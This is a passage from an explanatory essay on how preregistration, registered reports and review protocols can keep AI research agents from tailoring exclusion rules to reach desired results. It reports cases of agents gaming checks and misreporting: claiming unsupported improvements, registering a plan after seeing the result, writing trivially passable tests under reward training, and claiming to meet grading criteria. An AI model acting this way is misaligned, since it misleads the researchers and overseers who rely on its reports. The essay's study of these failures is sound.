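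The fixed pools that Xiao and colleagues used would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could give the same agent the same pool with and without a stated target, and log each exclusion with its reason and the study's effect. If the agent narrows the pool to reach the target, the studies it excludes when given a target should have less favorable effects than the ones it excludes otherwise. The pool would need some studies that neither clearly meet nor clearly fail the criteria, like the working paper in the four-study example.

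## Preregistration of exclusion rules

A researcher can keep the results from influencing an exclusion rule by writing the rule into a preregistration. A training sheet from the NIH, the US medical research agency, defines exclusion criteria as standards set out before a study or review, so a rule written after seeing the results does not meet the definition.

Preregistration has uses beyond fixing exclusion rules. *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a philosophy paper accepted for a 2026 conference, describes it as a tool against publication bias, the tendency of studies without significant results to stay unpublished. Even a registry entry without exclusion rules helps with this, because it records that the study existed. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, counts over half a million entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical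 trials, and more than 100,000 public registrations on the Open Science Framework (OSF), where researchers store plans and data. These counts don't measure how many entries fix the analytic sample.

### Would two strangers drop the same rows?

AsPredicted, a registry run at the University of Pennsylvania, has a form with eight fields. In the sixth, researchers define outliers, say how they will handle them and give their rules for excluding observations. The OSF's standard form has questions on the same points and another about missing data.

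An AsPredicted entry for a planned study of 650 people who write prompts to a language model contains both an exact exclusion rule and a vague one. The exact rule excludes anyone who fails to answer "What is 5+2?", which leaves almost no room for judgment. The vague rule excludes people whose prompts "consistently indicate low effort", such as "hi" or "next". It could cover someone who wrote "hi" once and then nine serious prompts, or only someone who never wrote anything else. One reader might drop 10 people and another 60, and a researcher who had seen the results could choose the reading that gave the preferred result.

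An exact entry takes more words:

| Vague entry | Entry that two strangers would apply identically |
|---|---|
| We will exclude low-effort participants. | Drop a participant if at least half of their prompts have fewer than three words, counting words by splitting at spaces. |
| We will exclude people who take part twice. | Keep the first completed session for each participant ID and drop later ones. |
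| We will exclude sessions with technical problems. | Drop a session if the server log shows an outage of more than 60 seconds during it. |
| We will remove outliers. | After the steps above, calculate the median and the median absolute deviation (× 1.4826) of all scores, with both conditions together. Drop scores more than three such deviations from the median. Do this once. |
| (Nothing about other cases) | Keep every case that no rule above removes. |

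The outlier rule needs this much detail even though its main idea is simple. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the scores' distances from their median. One extreme score hardly changes the MAD, but it can inflate the standard deviation so much that a cutoff based on the standard deviation misses that score.

Suppose the plan for the ten-person experiment had read only "remove scores more than three MADs from the median". If the analyst calculates both within the treated group, the median is 12 and the MAD is 1. Analysts usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which puts the lower limit at about 7.6, so the score of 5 is removed. If the analyst calculates both across all ten people, the median is 11 and the MAD is 1.5, so the lower limit is about 4.3 and the 5 stays. The p-value is 0.04 without that score and 0.58 with it.

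Adding "across all ten people" to the plan would still not settle whether to exclude the 5. R's standard function for the median absolute deviation multiplies by 1.4826 by default, but the one in SciPy, a Python library, does not. Without the multiplier, the limit is 6.5 and the 5 is excluded again. Registering the code that makes the exclusions avoids this kind of dispute, and a research agent can write that code in seconds.

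A plan can't foresee every problem, so it can name someone to decide unexpected cases, like the frozen tumour samples, without knowing the hypothesis or the results. With an agent, that could be a separate session with access to the suspicious row and its history but not to the outcome or the treatment group.

An exact rule can still be a poor one. The same AsPredicted entry keeps only people who complete the whole experiment. Anyone could apply that rule, but if one condition makes people give up, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, as with the finishers in the job programme.

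### What plans have done for human research

Bakker and colleagues (2020) found that plans written on a detailed OSF form left researchers fewer choices to exploit later than plans written on an open-ended one, though they still left some. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked early preregistered articles in a leading psychology journal against their plans. Nearly all the studies had departed from the plan, and most did not disclose every departure. A departure can be an improvement, but readers who trust the preregistration badge will not know to judge one that is undisclosed.

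In economics, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found no meaningful sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking in randomized trials, but trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed less of it. Researchers who write detailed plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference makes sense, because a registry entry that gives only an outcome and a sample size lets an analyst decide later whom to exclude.

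Vaccaro is more optimistic, saying that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but the evidence cited for this is weaker than it sounds. Of the three papers cited, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) did not find smaller effects or fewer positive results in preregistered psychology studies. Another compared ordinary articles with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and accepts the article before the results exist, so it cannot show the effect of preregistration without that review.

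Szollosi and colleagues (2020) object that preregistration does not improve a weak theory. If a theory does not specify which people or measures a test should use, preregistering an arbitrary choice does not make it less arbitrary. In the job programme, a plan could exclude everyone who left in the first week. The p-value would be valid for the remaining participants, but nobody would have explained why the cut-off was a week and not a month.

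Lakens instead defends preregistration because it lets readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely the test was to contradict the claim if the claim was false. A false claim has about a 5% chance of passing with one registered outlier rule, but almost a 30% chance if the analyst can choose among the 12 outlier methods that Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated. Papers reporting these two tests could print the same p-value, so a reader would need the preregistered plan to know which test the claim had passed.

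Both arguments hold, because one is about whether the exclusion rule is sensible and the other is about whether the result influenced the choice of rule. The second matters more with agents, because they can give a sensible reason for almost any rule.

### When the agent has already opened the data

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* stresses that preregistration protects a study because the data do not yet exist when the researcher commits to a plan. Agents usually work on existing data, so it matters whether the agent wrote the plan before it opened the file.

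An agent that opens the data before writing its plan has not preregistered anything, regardless of the registration date. Suppose an agent tries the 12 outlier methods, finds one that gives a significant result, and then registers a plan that specifies this method. Even if the plan is precise and the agent follows it exactly, the false-positive rate is still almost 30%.

Agents tend to open files first because that is how they learn what the columns contain. Telling them to wait may not be enough. In the immigration experiment, the researchers asked agents to finish a written plan before analyzing any data, but an instruction is not a barrier. A researcher could set up a real one as follows:

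1. Give the agent the codebook and a fake file with the same columns and random values.
2. Have it write the exclusion code and test it on the fake file.
3. Deposit the code and the plan with a registry that records the date.
4. Copy the real data into the agent's folder only after that.
5. Keep the session log, which shows when the agent first read the real file.

Preregistering exclusion rules works best for private data. An agent with web access could download a public dataset, and the model may have learned published results from that dataset during training.

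Even in a careful system, an agent can see results before it writes its plan. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a coding agent choose its own questions, run the studies and write the papers. The agent saved a dated plan before the experiments that used it, but its instructions also required short feasibility probes on its three best candidate questions before it chose one. A probe that only checks whether a file will download is harmless, but one that prints an estimate shows the agent a result before the plan is written. A reader would need the log to know whether that had happened.

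### Locks and what they leave out

A plan protects the result only if the code that runs is the code in the plan. One way to check this is with a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash.

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) tested three language models as managers of simulated greenhouses, giving each agent a year to find a good growing policy. Before the main run, they locked the code, settings, prompts and model versions, and the run could not start unless the hashes of all 167 locked files matched. They also published hashes of the secret numbers that determined the test sites, combining each number with a random string before hashing so that nobody could find the number by trying likely values.

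The study's plan specified in advance that a run would still count as a result if the model sent malformed replies, used up its budget or had to fall back on its initial recommendation. Without this rule, someone could have excluded those runs as technical failures. One model averaged 12 format errors per campaign when it could read measurements during the season, compared with about one for each of the other two models.

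The lock did not cover the preregistration documents. Ding and Feng uploaded them before the run but recorded their hashes only afterwards, so the software would have started even if someone had edited the written plan. The dated upload partly makes up for this. The gap would matter most for a rule that existed only in prose, such as an acceptable reason for excluding a run.

A hash of the file containing the exclusion rules shows that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. It does not show whether whoever wrote the rules had already seen the data, and it shows a date only if an outsider holds a dated copy. If an agent can edit both the file and the stored hash, the hash gives no protection.

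Locks also have to let researchers correct mistakes. After the first part of the run, Ding and Feng discovered that their code had passed some inputs in the wrong order to the baseline, a conventional optimization program that the models were compared against. They fixed the error under a new lock, reran all 192 baseline campaigns and the affected parts of 26 agent campaigns, and published the old and new results side by side. The baseline's average score rose from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre, and its lead over one model, GLM-5.3 Flash, grew from 1.43 euros (p = 0.29) to 3.99 (p < 0.001).

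A late change that turns a non-significant difference into a significant one deserves suspicion. Here the change was justified regardless of its effect on the result, because the wrong order had roughly doubled the error of a prediction tool that the baseline used, as measured on separate development data. The old figures are still available to anyone who disagrees with the change.

### Experiments on language models

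Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments in which language models are the participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. Exclusion rules in these experiments mostly apply to the model's answers. Suppose a researcher offers a model the same deal 100 times, and it accepts 60 times, declines 20 times and refuses to answer 20 times. Leaving out the refusals gives an acceptance rate of 75%, while counting them as declining gives 60%. Asking again until the model answers could give anything from 60% to 80%.

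The template requires researchers to choose in advance how to handle refused, malformed and filtered answers. They must also report how many prompts and models they tried during piloting and whether the results shaped their hypothesis, and attest that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that this does not guarantee honesty but thinks it makes dishonesty more damaging to a researcher's reputation. When an agent does the piloting, the person who signs has to find out which prompts and models it tried.

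To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the pull that an arbitrary number has on a later estimate. The study crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers (keep or exclude), for a total of 2,430 specifications. Their results ranged from a reverse effect to one above 1.0 on an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

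The simulation's 2,430 specifications provide limited evidence about exclusion rules because the effect of the outlier rule isn't reported separately. Anyone with the data could calculate it, since the specifications form 1,215 pairs that differ only in whether outliers are kept. Some of the spread in results may also come from real differences in how strongly an anchor affects the nine models, rather than from analytic flexibility.

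Vaccaro also argues that preregistration matters more for an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions. Some economists see little benefit in preregistering such experiments, because they think preregistration works for traditional experiments only where high costs already discourage repeated attempts. Rerunning published code, which others would rely on because anyone can rerun a cheap experiment, repeats the original exclusion rule, so a result that someone selected will usually come back. The low price also makes it easy to register many plans and publish the one that worked. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries and the OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. An agent could reword each plan to avoid being blocked,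 so the OSF's rule is probably the better safeguard.

### Waiting for the next model

When a language model labels or generates the data, a researcher can always test a plan on that model before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests perfecting the procedure on current models, registering it with rules for which future models are eligible, and running the real analysis on the first eligible release. In the period studied, the median wait was about ten days.

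The paper tested this on two tasks with no true effect. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The reviews presumably predate the tools that could have written them. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. A prompt or setting counted as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or pick the second day at least 53% of the time. Of the hacks that worked on one model, 17 of 23 failed on the next model in the first task, and 32 of 44 failed in the second. In the paper's preregistered test, 6 of 7 failed.

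The 53% threshold is low, since a fair coin would reach it in about 31% of sets of 100 tosses. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached it. If a hack's success on one model did not predict its success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, close to the observed 73%. So the protocol seems to cancel the advantage of picking a favorable prompt, as preregistration is supposed to do, but it cannot reduce the task's ordinary error rate.

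The paper gives 59% as the threshold for significance in a one-sided test. Only two diary results reach it, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The higher one, 62.90%, is possible only if the model picked the second day in 39 of 62 valid answers, so 38 of its 100 answers must have been discarded. The paper's exclusion rule discards an answer that is invalid twice, and a model's results only when more than half of its answers are invalid. A limit of 30% would have removed this result. Either limit is defensible, so the plan has to specify one.

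Waiting for a new model does not help with an existing survey, because the next agent would get the same file. A researcher who already knew which exclusions gave the desired result could register those.

### A pilot that became one of the five

Fujimura planned to count five runs of the research system (015 to 019) and exclude a pilot (run 014). He or she preregistered that every run that started would be reported and that none would be excluded or repeated once its result was known. After seeing the results of runs 015 to 017, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as the first of the five, on the grounds that its instructions, models and settings were the same. Run 019 never took place. The paper reports all this as a deviation.

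Because the paper gives the results of each run separately, a reader can take the pilot out again:

| | With the pilot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced a finished paper | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Lowest true completion rate compatible with this (95% interval) | 48% | 40% |
| Papers with a negative or null main result | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Mean score from reviewer Gemini 4 Argon (out of 10) | 5.4 | 5.5 |
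| Mean score from reviewer Muse Wonder (out of 10) | 4.1 | 4.25 |

Counting the pilot slightly lowered the review scores, so the amendment does not appear to be an attempt to make the system look better. It also came before run 018 started, so that run's result cannot have influenced it.

Because run 019 was cancelled, readers cannot know whether it would have succeeded. If it had failed, the paper could not have said that all five runs succeeded. Disclosure lets readers recalculate a result from existing data, but it cannot supply data that nobody collected. A less candid researcher could cancel remaining runs to stop while every completed run had succeeded.

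The paper's other deviation was easier to repair. Gemini 4 Argon first reviewed the papers as plain text and later as PDFs, and Fujimura chose the PDF reviews as the main result after seeing the plain-text scores. Both sets are public and both average 5.4, so the choice did not affect the result.

The agent did not always keep to its own plans either. In run 018, it tested whether features from satellite images helped to match similar wetlands, and it wrote a rule beforehand for when to qualify its claim. In planned checks, scrambled features changed the results as much as the real ones did, but the agent claimed an improvement in the abstract of its first draft without applying the rule. In run 017, it began the abstract with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The reviewer, a separate agent with access to the full records, caught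 both problems, and the agent stated in the final version of run 018 that the improvement was not established.

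## Registered reports: review of the criteria before the results exist

With an ordinary preregistration, nobody has to approve the exclusion rules or check that the researcher followed them, and undisclosed departures are common. A registered report requires both steps. Reviewers assess the plan before the results exist, and the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results are. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) date the proposal to 2012 and explain that the format keeps a study's outcome from influencing how reviewers judge the study. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that over 300 journals have adopted it.

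A study goes through these steps:

1. At Stage 1, the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan.
2. Reviewers assess the plan and usually ask for changes.
3. If the plan is good enough, the journal gives it in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished article if the authors follow the plan.
4. The authors collect or open the data and run the analysis.
5. At Stage 2, reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions.

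### What reviewers ask about the sample

Under the published criteria of PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews such studies in all fields, reviewers consider whether the inclusion and exclusion rules are sound, whether the planned sample can give a clear answer, and whether the plan is detailed enough to prevent undisclosed flexibility. Instructions from Cambridge University Press also call for objective rules for exclusions due to technical errors.

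Reviewers also look for outcome-neutral checks, which test whether the data can answer the question. The authors must design these checks before they know the results. PCI Registered Reports gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth. In the job programme, a similar check could be whether people with more schooling earn more. If they don't, something may be wrong with the earnings data, whether or not the programme seems to work.

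One published registered report is Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, which asks whether registered reports in sport and exercise science support their hypotheses less often than traditional articles do. The platform's criteria apply to it as follows:

| What a reviewer would ask | What the study did |
|---|---|
| Which articles count? | Registered reports with at least one hypothesis, found by searching titles and abstracts for "registered report" |
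| What is the comparison? | 59 traditional articles, matched by journal and publication year |
| Is the sample large enough? | It screened 4,693 records and found ten eligible registered reports |
| Are the data reliable? | Two authors independently reviewed the 14 full texts |

The first hypothesis was supported in 70% of the registered reports and 86% of the traditional articles (p = 0.095). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.19. If these were the true rates, a study this small would find a significant difference less than 40% of the time, even with a one-sided test. Replacing one of the seven supportive registered reports with an unsupportive one would have lowered the one-sided p-value to about 0.02. With so few articles, the rule for which ones to include has to be set before the analysis.

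### Evidence on results and quality

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports are less affected by publication bias, inflated false-positive rates or both.

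Authors may also choose different hypotheses for this format. A guarantee of publication is more useful to a team testing a doubtful claim than to one confident of a positive result. But this cannot easily explain a 96% rate of support, because with 80% power, researchers who tested only true hypotheses and published everything would find support 80% of the time.

*Registered reports: an early example and analysis* found that, in one parapsychology journal, 8.4% of 131 tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in other papers. If extrasensory perception does not exist, all these hypotheses are false, so differences in the hypotheses tested cannot explain the gap. The 95% interval for the registered reports, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes the 5% expected by chance. However, researchers who chose to register may have been more careful, which could explain part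 of the gap.

In sport science, Tsai and colleagues found a larger difference when they counted every hypothesis. Registered reports supported 54% of 41 hypotheses, and traditional articles supported 79% of 162 (p < 0.001). The 41 hypotheses came from only ten articles, so if the test treated them as independent, the p-value is too small. The 79% baseline is also uncertain, because *The Uptake of Preregistration* found support for the hypothesis in only 55.5% of the 1,206 sports-science articles that had one, though it selected and counted articles differently.

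None of these comparisons shows that researchers adjusted their samples less. Suppose 44% of all psychology studies support their first hypothesis, and all of those are published. If only about one in 30 of the other studies were published, 96% of published studies would support their first hypothesis, even if nobody had dropped an inconvenient participant. This difference matters for agents because a journal's selection of studies has no direct counterpart inside a single analysis.

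The evidence on quality is also observational. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) had 353 researchers review papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles in psychology and neuroscience. Registered reports did better on 19 measures, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The center promotes the format and employs several of the study's authors. Reviewers rated the registered reports as no less creative or novel than the comparison articles, although a common worry had been that the format would reduce both qualities.

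O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, but did not establish why. A randomized trial could, and Nosek (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, but no results seem to have appeared. The trials described in the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* test a related policy for revising papers. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the psychology research, found limited evidence and noted that the benefits may depend on the quality of the reviewing.

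### Data that already exist

An agent usually starts with a dataset someone else collected. Some journals accept registered reports only for data that do not exist yet, but PCI Registered Reports also accepts existing data and grades the risk of bias on six levels. The last column of the table below applies these levels to an agent.

| Level | What the authors can say | An agent in a similar position |
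|---|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet | It writes the plan before the survey begins |
| 5 | The data exist, and we can prove we have not had access | The file is on another system, and access records prove it |
| 4 | We have not had access, but cannot prove it | The same, without the records |
| 3 | We have access but have not looked at the data | The file is in its folder, unopened |
| 2 | We have looked, but not at the key variables | It has opened a copy without the earnings column |
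| 1 | We have seen the key variables but not run the planned analyses | It has printed some rows, including earnings |

Authors who already know the outcome of the planned analysis are not eligible. An agent can drop to Level 1 in seconds by printing a few rows to see what the columns contain, and it becomes ineligible if it also tries the planned comparison. The level must also reflect what the user has seen, since a user who has seen the results can steer the plan.

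Levels 3 and 4 depend on the authors' word, which is not enough when an agent does the analysis. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies under a human author's direction. One analysis was registered a day after its result had been computed, in a document that said the registration came first. The project's dated files revealed the error, and the paper discloses it. A complete log could give a reviewer better evidence than most human researchers can offer, although it cannot show whether the model was trained on published results from the same dataset.

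At Levels 1 and 2, authors usually need extra precautions, such as a stricter significance threshold, several alternative analyses or a blinded analyst. The blinded analyst could again be a separate agent session. In an A/B test, for example, it would receive the data with the version labels shuffled, decide which days to exclude, and save the list before anyone restored the labels. It could still exclude a good day by mistake, but without knowing which version the exclusion helped.

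### Scoring an agent on adherence

Researchers writing an ordinary article have a motive to adjust the sample, because positive results are easier to publish. Once a journal has accepted a registered report in principle, it will publish even a null result if the researchers follow the plan, but it may refuse to publish if they change the sample. O'Mahony found that registered reports with more positive findings tended to get more citations, so some motive remains.

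An agent's target can come from its training or from the person giving it the task. The counterpart of in-principle acceptance would be a score that ignores the size and direction of the estimate. Such a score could measure adherence, meaning whether the agent kept and dropped the rows that the approved criteria require, and completeness, meaning whether it reported every planned analysis and accounted for every row. Suppose the approved plan for the job programme counts everyone who enrolled:

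| What the agent reports | Scored on reaching $1,500 | Scored on adherence and completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A gain of $1,000 for all 100 people | Fails | Passes |
| A gain of $2,000 for the 60 who finished | Passes | Fails, because 40 people are missing |
| $1,000 for everyone, plus $2,000 for finishers as an exploratory result | Fails | Passes |

The plan needs a review separate from checking whether the agent followed it. An agent that wrote its own criteria and was judged only on following them would do best by choosing rules that are easy to follow, whether or not they suit the question.

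The closest test of this idea in training comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. They had a language model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the first step partly for what it made possible later, so the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. MONA instead trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be. With criteria *c*, the two objectives are:

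- ordinary training: reward(*c*) + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward(*c*) + approval(*c*)

Under MONA, the model stopped writing trivial tests. An agent can likewise write exclusion criteria that make its next step easy, and approving the criteria before the analysis removes the reward for doing so. When approval depended on outcomes, the problem could return, as it would if journals reviewed the plan after seeing the results.

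MONA does not prevent an agent from gaming a single step. If the final analysis earns a reward for a positive finding, the agent can drop rows in that step, so it needs a neutral score as well. The experiment used an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and did not involve data analysis.

### What has been tested

No published experiment appears to have given the same agent the same data and varied only whether its score depended on the result. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) varied what the user seemed to want and found that the tone of the agents' reports changed far more than the facts they reported. But pressure from a user could affect an agent differently than a score does.

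In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that restricts what brain-imaging agents may report. The system fixes the plan before reading any outcome data, then uses coded checks to determine whether each claim passes. It supported at most 3% of 150 deliberately flawed claims, compared with 23% to 38% for other methods, and recovered up to 61% of claims that the literature supports. The flaws match those the checks test for, which partly explains the low error rate. The checks also require a significant result, so the system withholds null findings that a registered report would publish.

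Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, come closer to treating a null result as a completed analysis. In one case, their agent found no support for five planned associations between brain connectivity and behavior, and the system used that result to plan a replication. In another case, an agent counted significant effects in the wrong direction as support for the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, but a person caught it.

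A neutral score may matter less if agents have no strong preference for positive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 people expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, but the agents dropped marketable claims in favor of negative results. Some collaborators complained that settling on a negative result too early was a kind of reward hacking. Their complaint is a reason to score completeness too, though two case studies are too few to establish how common either behavior is.

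Agents can also learn to game a score for adherence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one training method produced a model that often claimed to meet the grading criteria without providing the required content. When the same judge was told to ignore such claims, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a checklist for medical consultations raised coverage by five points but lowered appropriateness by 28. An agent scored on completeness could similarly bury the main result under dozens of minor analyses.

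When exclusion rules are exact, code can avoid the first problem by comparing the rows the agent kept with the rows the plan requires. Criteria that need judgment, such as whether a study measures persuasion, are harder to score. Automated checks can also work correctly and still miss an error. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, they confirmed that the code was identical across conditions, but for 384 readings every condition showed the same wrong program.

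### Delay, reviewers' time and rigidity

Authors normally have to wait for approval before they collect data. PCI Registered Reports lets those with a fixed start date begin before approval, but the study then drops from Level 6 to Level 3 or below, and reviewers may reject it for faults the authors can no longer fix. One accepted plan on the platform went through two rounds of in-depth review. An agent can finish an analysis in minutes, so the wait for review would be long by comparison, and the reviewers' time would cost far more than the analysis.

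But one approved plan can cover many analyses. PCI Registered Reports accepts "programmatic" plans that lead to several articles. Similarly, Meta could ask reviewers to approve one list of reasons for excluding a day's data, then apply that list to every A/B test.

The format is also rigid. Even a minor departure from the approved procedures can lead to rejection, and authors who withdraw after acceptance leave a public record of the reason. Authors can ask to make an essential change, and the platform is likely to approve it quickly if it adds little risk of bias. Someone who discovered the frozen Friday tumour samples before seeing the results could make such a request. An agent that discovered them overnight would have to wait for an answer, or finish the planned analysis with the Friday samples included and report the version without them as exploratory.

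## Systematic-review protocols

A systematic review is a literature review that tries to find every study on a question and selects among them by stated rules. Reviewers set those rules in a review protocol before they start the search. Health researchers have worked this way for decades, and several teams have compared finished reviews with their protocols, so there is decent evidence on how well the practice works. Unlike new experiments, reviews usually draw on studies that already exist, so there is a risk that whoever writes the criteria already knows the results.

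### How health reviewers define an eligible study

Health reviewers usually define eligible studies by population, intervention, comparator, outcome and study design, or PICOS for short. For the reading course in the four-study example, a first draft might look like this:

| Element | Question | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Who took part? | Struggling readers |
| Intervention | What did they receive? | The reading course, for at least eight weeks |
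| Comparator | What was the alternative? | Ordinary lessons |
| Outcome | What did the researchers measure? | A score on any literacy test |
| Study design | How did they form the groups? | At random |

Changing any eligibility criterion can remove a study. If the least favorable of four studies tested only spelling, for example, changing the required outcome to reading comprehension would exclude it.

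*Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015 statement* is a 17-item checklist for protocols, or 26 items counting sub-items. The eligibility item covers the PICOS elements and the years, languages and publication status that the review will accept. Authors who complete it would have to decide before the search whether to accept unpublished working papers.

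A protocol can complete the item and still have unclear criteria. *A descriptive analysis of the characteristics and the peer review process* examined reviewers' comments on 53 protocols in a journal with open peer review. Reviewers commented on the eligibility criteria in two-thirds of the protocols, and about 84% of those comments asked for a clearer description rather than a different rule.

Researchers can register a protocol for a health review in PROSPERO, a free public database that opened in 2011. Until then, according to *Why prospective registration of systematic reviews makes sense*, no register was open to everyone, and only about half of all reviews reported working from a protocol.

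Cochrane, which produces health reviews, publishes its own protocols and has a detailed manual, the Cochrane Handbook. The Handbook requires at least two people to judge independently whether each study is eligible. Review authors must also list the excluded studies that readers might expect to find, with reasons. They must keep an eligible study even if its results are not in a usable form, whereas AutoSynthesis dropped such studies. According to *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication* (Siebert, Caquelin and colleagues, 2023), the Handbook has since 2008 required review authors to report changes from the protocol. Since September 2013, Cochrane's editors have also checked that new reviews document and justify these changes.

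### Making "struggling readers" precise

"Struggling readers" could mean children with a diagnosis of dyslexia, children in the bottom quarter of their class, or children whose teachers were worried about them, so two screeners could accept different studies without either making a mistake.

A better draft would be "children aged 6 to 11 who scored below the 25th percentile on a standardized reading test". This still leaves open whether they took the test before the course and whether the percentile refers to their class or their country. It also doesn't cover a study in which only some of the children scored that low. A version that two strangers could apply identically needs several sentences:

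- Include a study if all the children were aged 6 to 11 when the course began and at least 80% of them scored below the 25th percentile, by national norms, on a standardized reading test taken in the previous six months.
- If fewer than 80% did, use only the results for those children. If the study does not report them separately, exclude it.
- If the report does not give the percentage, ask its authors. If they have not answered after four weeks, exclude the study and list it as "population unclear".

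Studies often mix patients who fit a review's criteria with patients who don't. *Diagnostic performance and reported diagnostic thresholds of serum and synovial host-response biomarkers*, a protocol for a review of tests for infected artificial joints, covers patients with inflammatory disease and excludes studies that do not give extractable results for them.

The 80% threshold in the first rule is also a choice. Suppose that in the least favorable study, 60% of the children scored below the 25th percentile, and their results aren't reported separately. The 80% rule excludes this study, which makes the pooled effect significant, while a 50% rule would include it. Both rules are equally precise, so readers can't tell from the rule's precision whether the authors chose 80% because of that study.

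Rewriting a criterion can also make it less clear. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of published reviews and measured how well the models agreed on each criterion, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In one review, agreement on a negative inclusion rule about software products rose from 0.14 to 0.75 after they turned it into a plain exclusion rule and spelled out an abbreviation. Agreement on another rewritten rule in the same review fell from 0.74 to 0.13.

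Splitting a long criterion had mixed results. The models' agreement was 0.48 on a rule that excluded articles not in English and articles that "merely describe" the use of prototypes. After the split, agreement was perfect on English but only 0.42 on prototypes. The split only separated an easy question from a hard one, which still needs a definition of "merely", though Huotala and colleagues count the result as a clear success for splitting.

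### How often reviews depart from their protocols

Silagy and colleagues (2002), cited in *The influence of the team in conducting a systematic review*, made an early comparison of reviews with their protocols and found major changes in nearly every review. Siebert and colleagues compared 194 reviews with their protocols and also summarized later work by Page and colleagues (2014), Koensgen and colleagues (2019) and Hu and colleagues (2021). The table also includes *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process* (Kirkham, Altman and Williamson, 2010) and *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, which covers reviews of a light therapy.

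| Comparison | Reviews | Share that departed from the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Silagy and colleagues | 47 Cochrane | 91% had a major change |
| Kirkham and colleagues | 288 Cochrane | 22% changed an outcome |
| Page and colleagues | 485 Cochrane | 38% changed a primary outcome |
| Koensgen and colleagues | Non-Cochrane | 92.5% had any change, and about 62.5% differed in eligibility criteria |
| Hu and colleagues | Non-Cochrane, in PROSPERO | 90% had a change in PICOS |
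| Siebert and colleagues | 97 Cochrane | 55% had a change in PICOS |
| Siebert and colleagues | 97 non-Cochrane | 67% had a change in PICOS |
| *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* | 129 registered | 22% had any change, and 5% had a major one |

These researchers counted different things, so the table does not show a trend. In the light-therapy reviews, the most common departure from protocol was searching an extra database, and only one review made a major change to its participant criteria. Still, changes to the PICOS elements are common enough that nobody should assume a finished review used the criteria in its protocol.

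Cochrane reviews differed from other reviews mainly in how often they disclosed changes. The 12-point difference in how many reviews changed a PICOS element could be chance (the 95% interval runs from −1 to 26 points). But Cochrane authors left 43% of their changes unreported, compared with 96% for other authors. For major changes, such as a new population or primary outcome, Cochrane authors left 10 of 35 unreported and other authors 44 of 46. Cochrane's disclosure rule probably explains part of this difference, although its authors may also be more careful in general. Siebert and colleagues note that disclosed changes are easier to detect, so they may have missed more changes in the other reviews.

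They suggest that journals assign one peer reviewer, or use software, to compare each review with its protocol. A language model could do this cheaply, and a person could check each difference in a few minutes.

### Whether the changes favor significant results

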